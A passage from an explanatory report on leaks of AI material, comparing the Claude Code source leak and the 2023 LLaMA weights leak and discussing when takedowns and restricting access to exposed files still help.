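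The takedowns did not reach Claw Code, a version that the developer Sigrid Jin rewrote in Python with help from OpenAI's Codex. Its creators say it contains none of Anthropic's files, according to heise online's *Claude Code Leak*. People copied Claw Code almost 100,000 times within days, according to Futurism's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users' Vulgar Language*.

Anthropic's copyright claim to the original code may also be weaker than it looks. O'Reilly's *Who Owns the Code Claude Wrote* discusses whether copyright protects a program written mostly by AI, as Anthropic's lead engineer had said Claude Code was. heise online puts Claude's share at about 90% and notes that US courts have denied copyright to works made entirely by AI. Human direction and editing could still qualify the code for copyright, and none of these accounts reports a court ruling on it. Organisations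 that write much of their software with AI should ask counsel about this before a leak, because copyright may be their main legal tool for removing copies.

Knowledge of the leaked design was still circulating in August, when *SDAD* (2026), a paper on software development with AI agents, used the design as an example, including Kairos and a memory feature called Auto Dream.

### Meta's LLaMA weights, 2023

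On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of four language models, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a noncommercial licence. A week later a user of the online forum 4chan leaked the whole package by posting a link to it, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. The largest model had 65 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they would take up 130 gigabytes, which fits easily on an ordinary hard drive.

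The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people download pieces of a file from one another. There was no central copy for Meta to delete, and anyone who downloaded the models could pass them on. CyberScoop reports that someone asked Meta to add the link to the company's own GitHub page.

In a notice dated 20 March, Meta (2023) tried to limit the spread by asking GitHub to remove a repository called llama-dl. GitHub applied the request to a network of 403 repositories. By then the link had been public for more than two weeks. Removing the repositories made the models slightly harder for casual users to find, but did not affect the copies people already had or the BitTorrent network.

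In June two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, complained that Meta's vetting of applicants seemed to have been minimal. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023) quotes their letter, in which they said the model was now available to anyone "without monitoring or oversight". Better vetting might have delayed the leak, but one dishonest or careless recipient is enough to cause one. Before giving complete weights to hundreds of people, a developer should decide whether it could accept full publication. If it couldn't, it should offer access through its own servers instead.

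| | Claude Code | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| What got out | Source code and product plans | Complete model weights |
| Reach of the takedown | About 8,100 repositories, then cut to 97 | 403 repositories |
| What remained available | A rewrite, private copies and public descriptions | Copies on BitTorrent and users' own machines |
| What the owner could still change | The product, its safeguards and its plans | Nothing in the leaked copies |

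Neither company regained control of its material. The takedowns may still have helped, because a business that wants to avoid a lawsuit is less likely to build on code or weights that the owner has publicly claimed. They would not deter criminals or foreign intelligence services. These groups are the main concern when material could contribute to serious harm, so the organisation should plan its defences for such material as if no takedown had happened.

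### When restricting a public record still helps

Some leaks are small enough to contain. Anthropic's exposed website drafts were in a store that few people seemed to know about, so closing it stopped new readers from finding the remaining files. US agencies must meet a similar practical test of containment before they reclassify a document they have released.

The best sign that restriction will work is that few copies exist. In another invented example, the logs for an exposed transcript show two downloads by the laboratory's own monitoring software, one by a search engine and one by an outside researcher. The laboratory can block public access to the file and ask the search engine and the researcher to delete their copies. It should still assess the harm as if the researcher had kept the transcript, since it can't verify the deletion.

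Restriction can also help when a file is public but hard to find. A design note on page 90 of an old appendix may have had no readers who understood its importance. Someone should search for its title and a few distinctive phrases that don't reveal the secret, using a computer outside the organisation and both an ordinary search engine and an AI search tool. If nothing turns up, it may be worth quietly replacing the appendix, but announcing the change could do more harm than leaving the appendix as it is.

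The third case is a leak that lacks an essential part. In the earlier example of a cheaper training method, an outsider who has the budget sheet and the configuration file still doesn't know which two mixtures of text the company used. The ticket that lists them is now more sensitive, and the company should tighten access to it. Similarly, a thief can't use an encrypted checkpoint without the key, and the organisation can destroy that key if it has another copy of the model. The H5N1 board applied the same reasoning when it advised Fouchier to leave out any further information that would let someone make a highly dangerous virus that can spread between mammals through the air.

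If none of these conditions applies, keeping the restriction mostly affects the organisation's own staff. After the Claude Code leak, for example, it would have made little sense to forbid an Anthropic safety researcher from discussing code that competitors were reading. The owner should record that the file is public, remove the restriction and check which related files the leak has made more sensitive.
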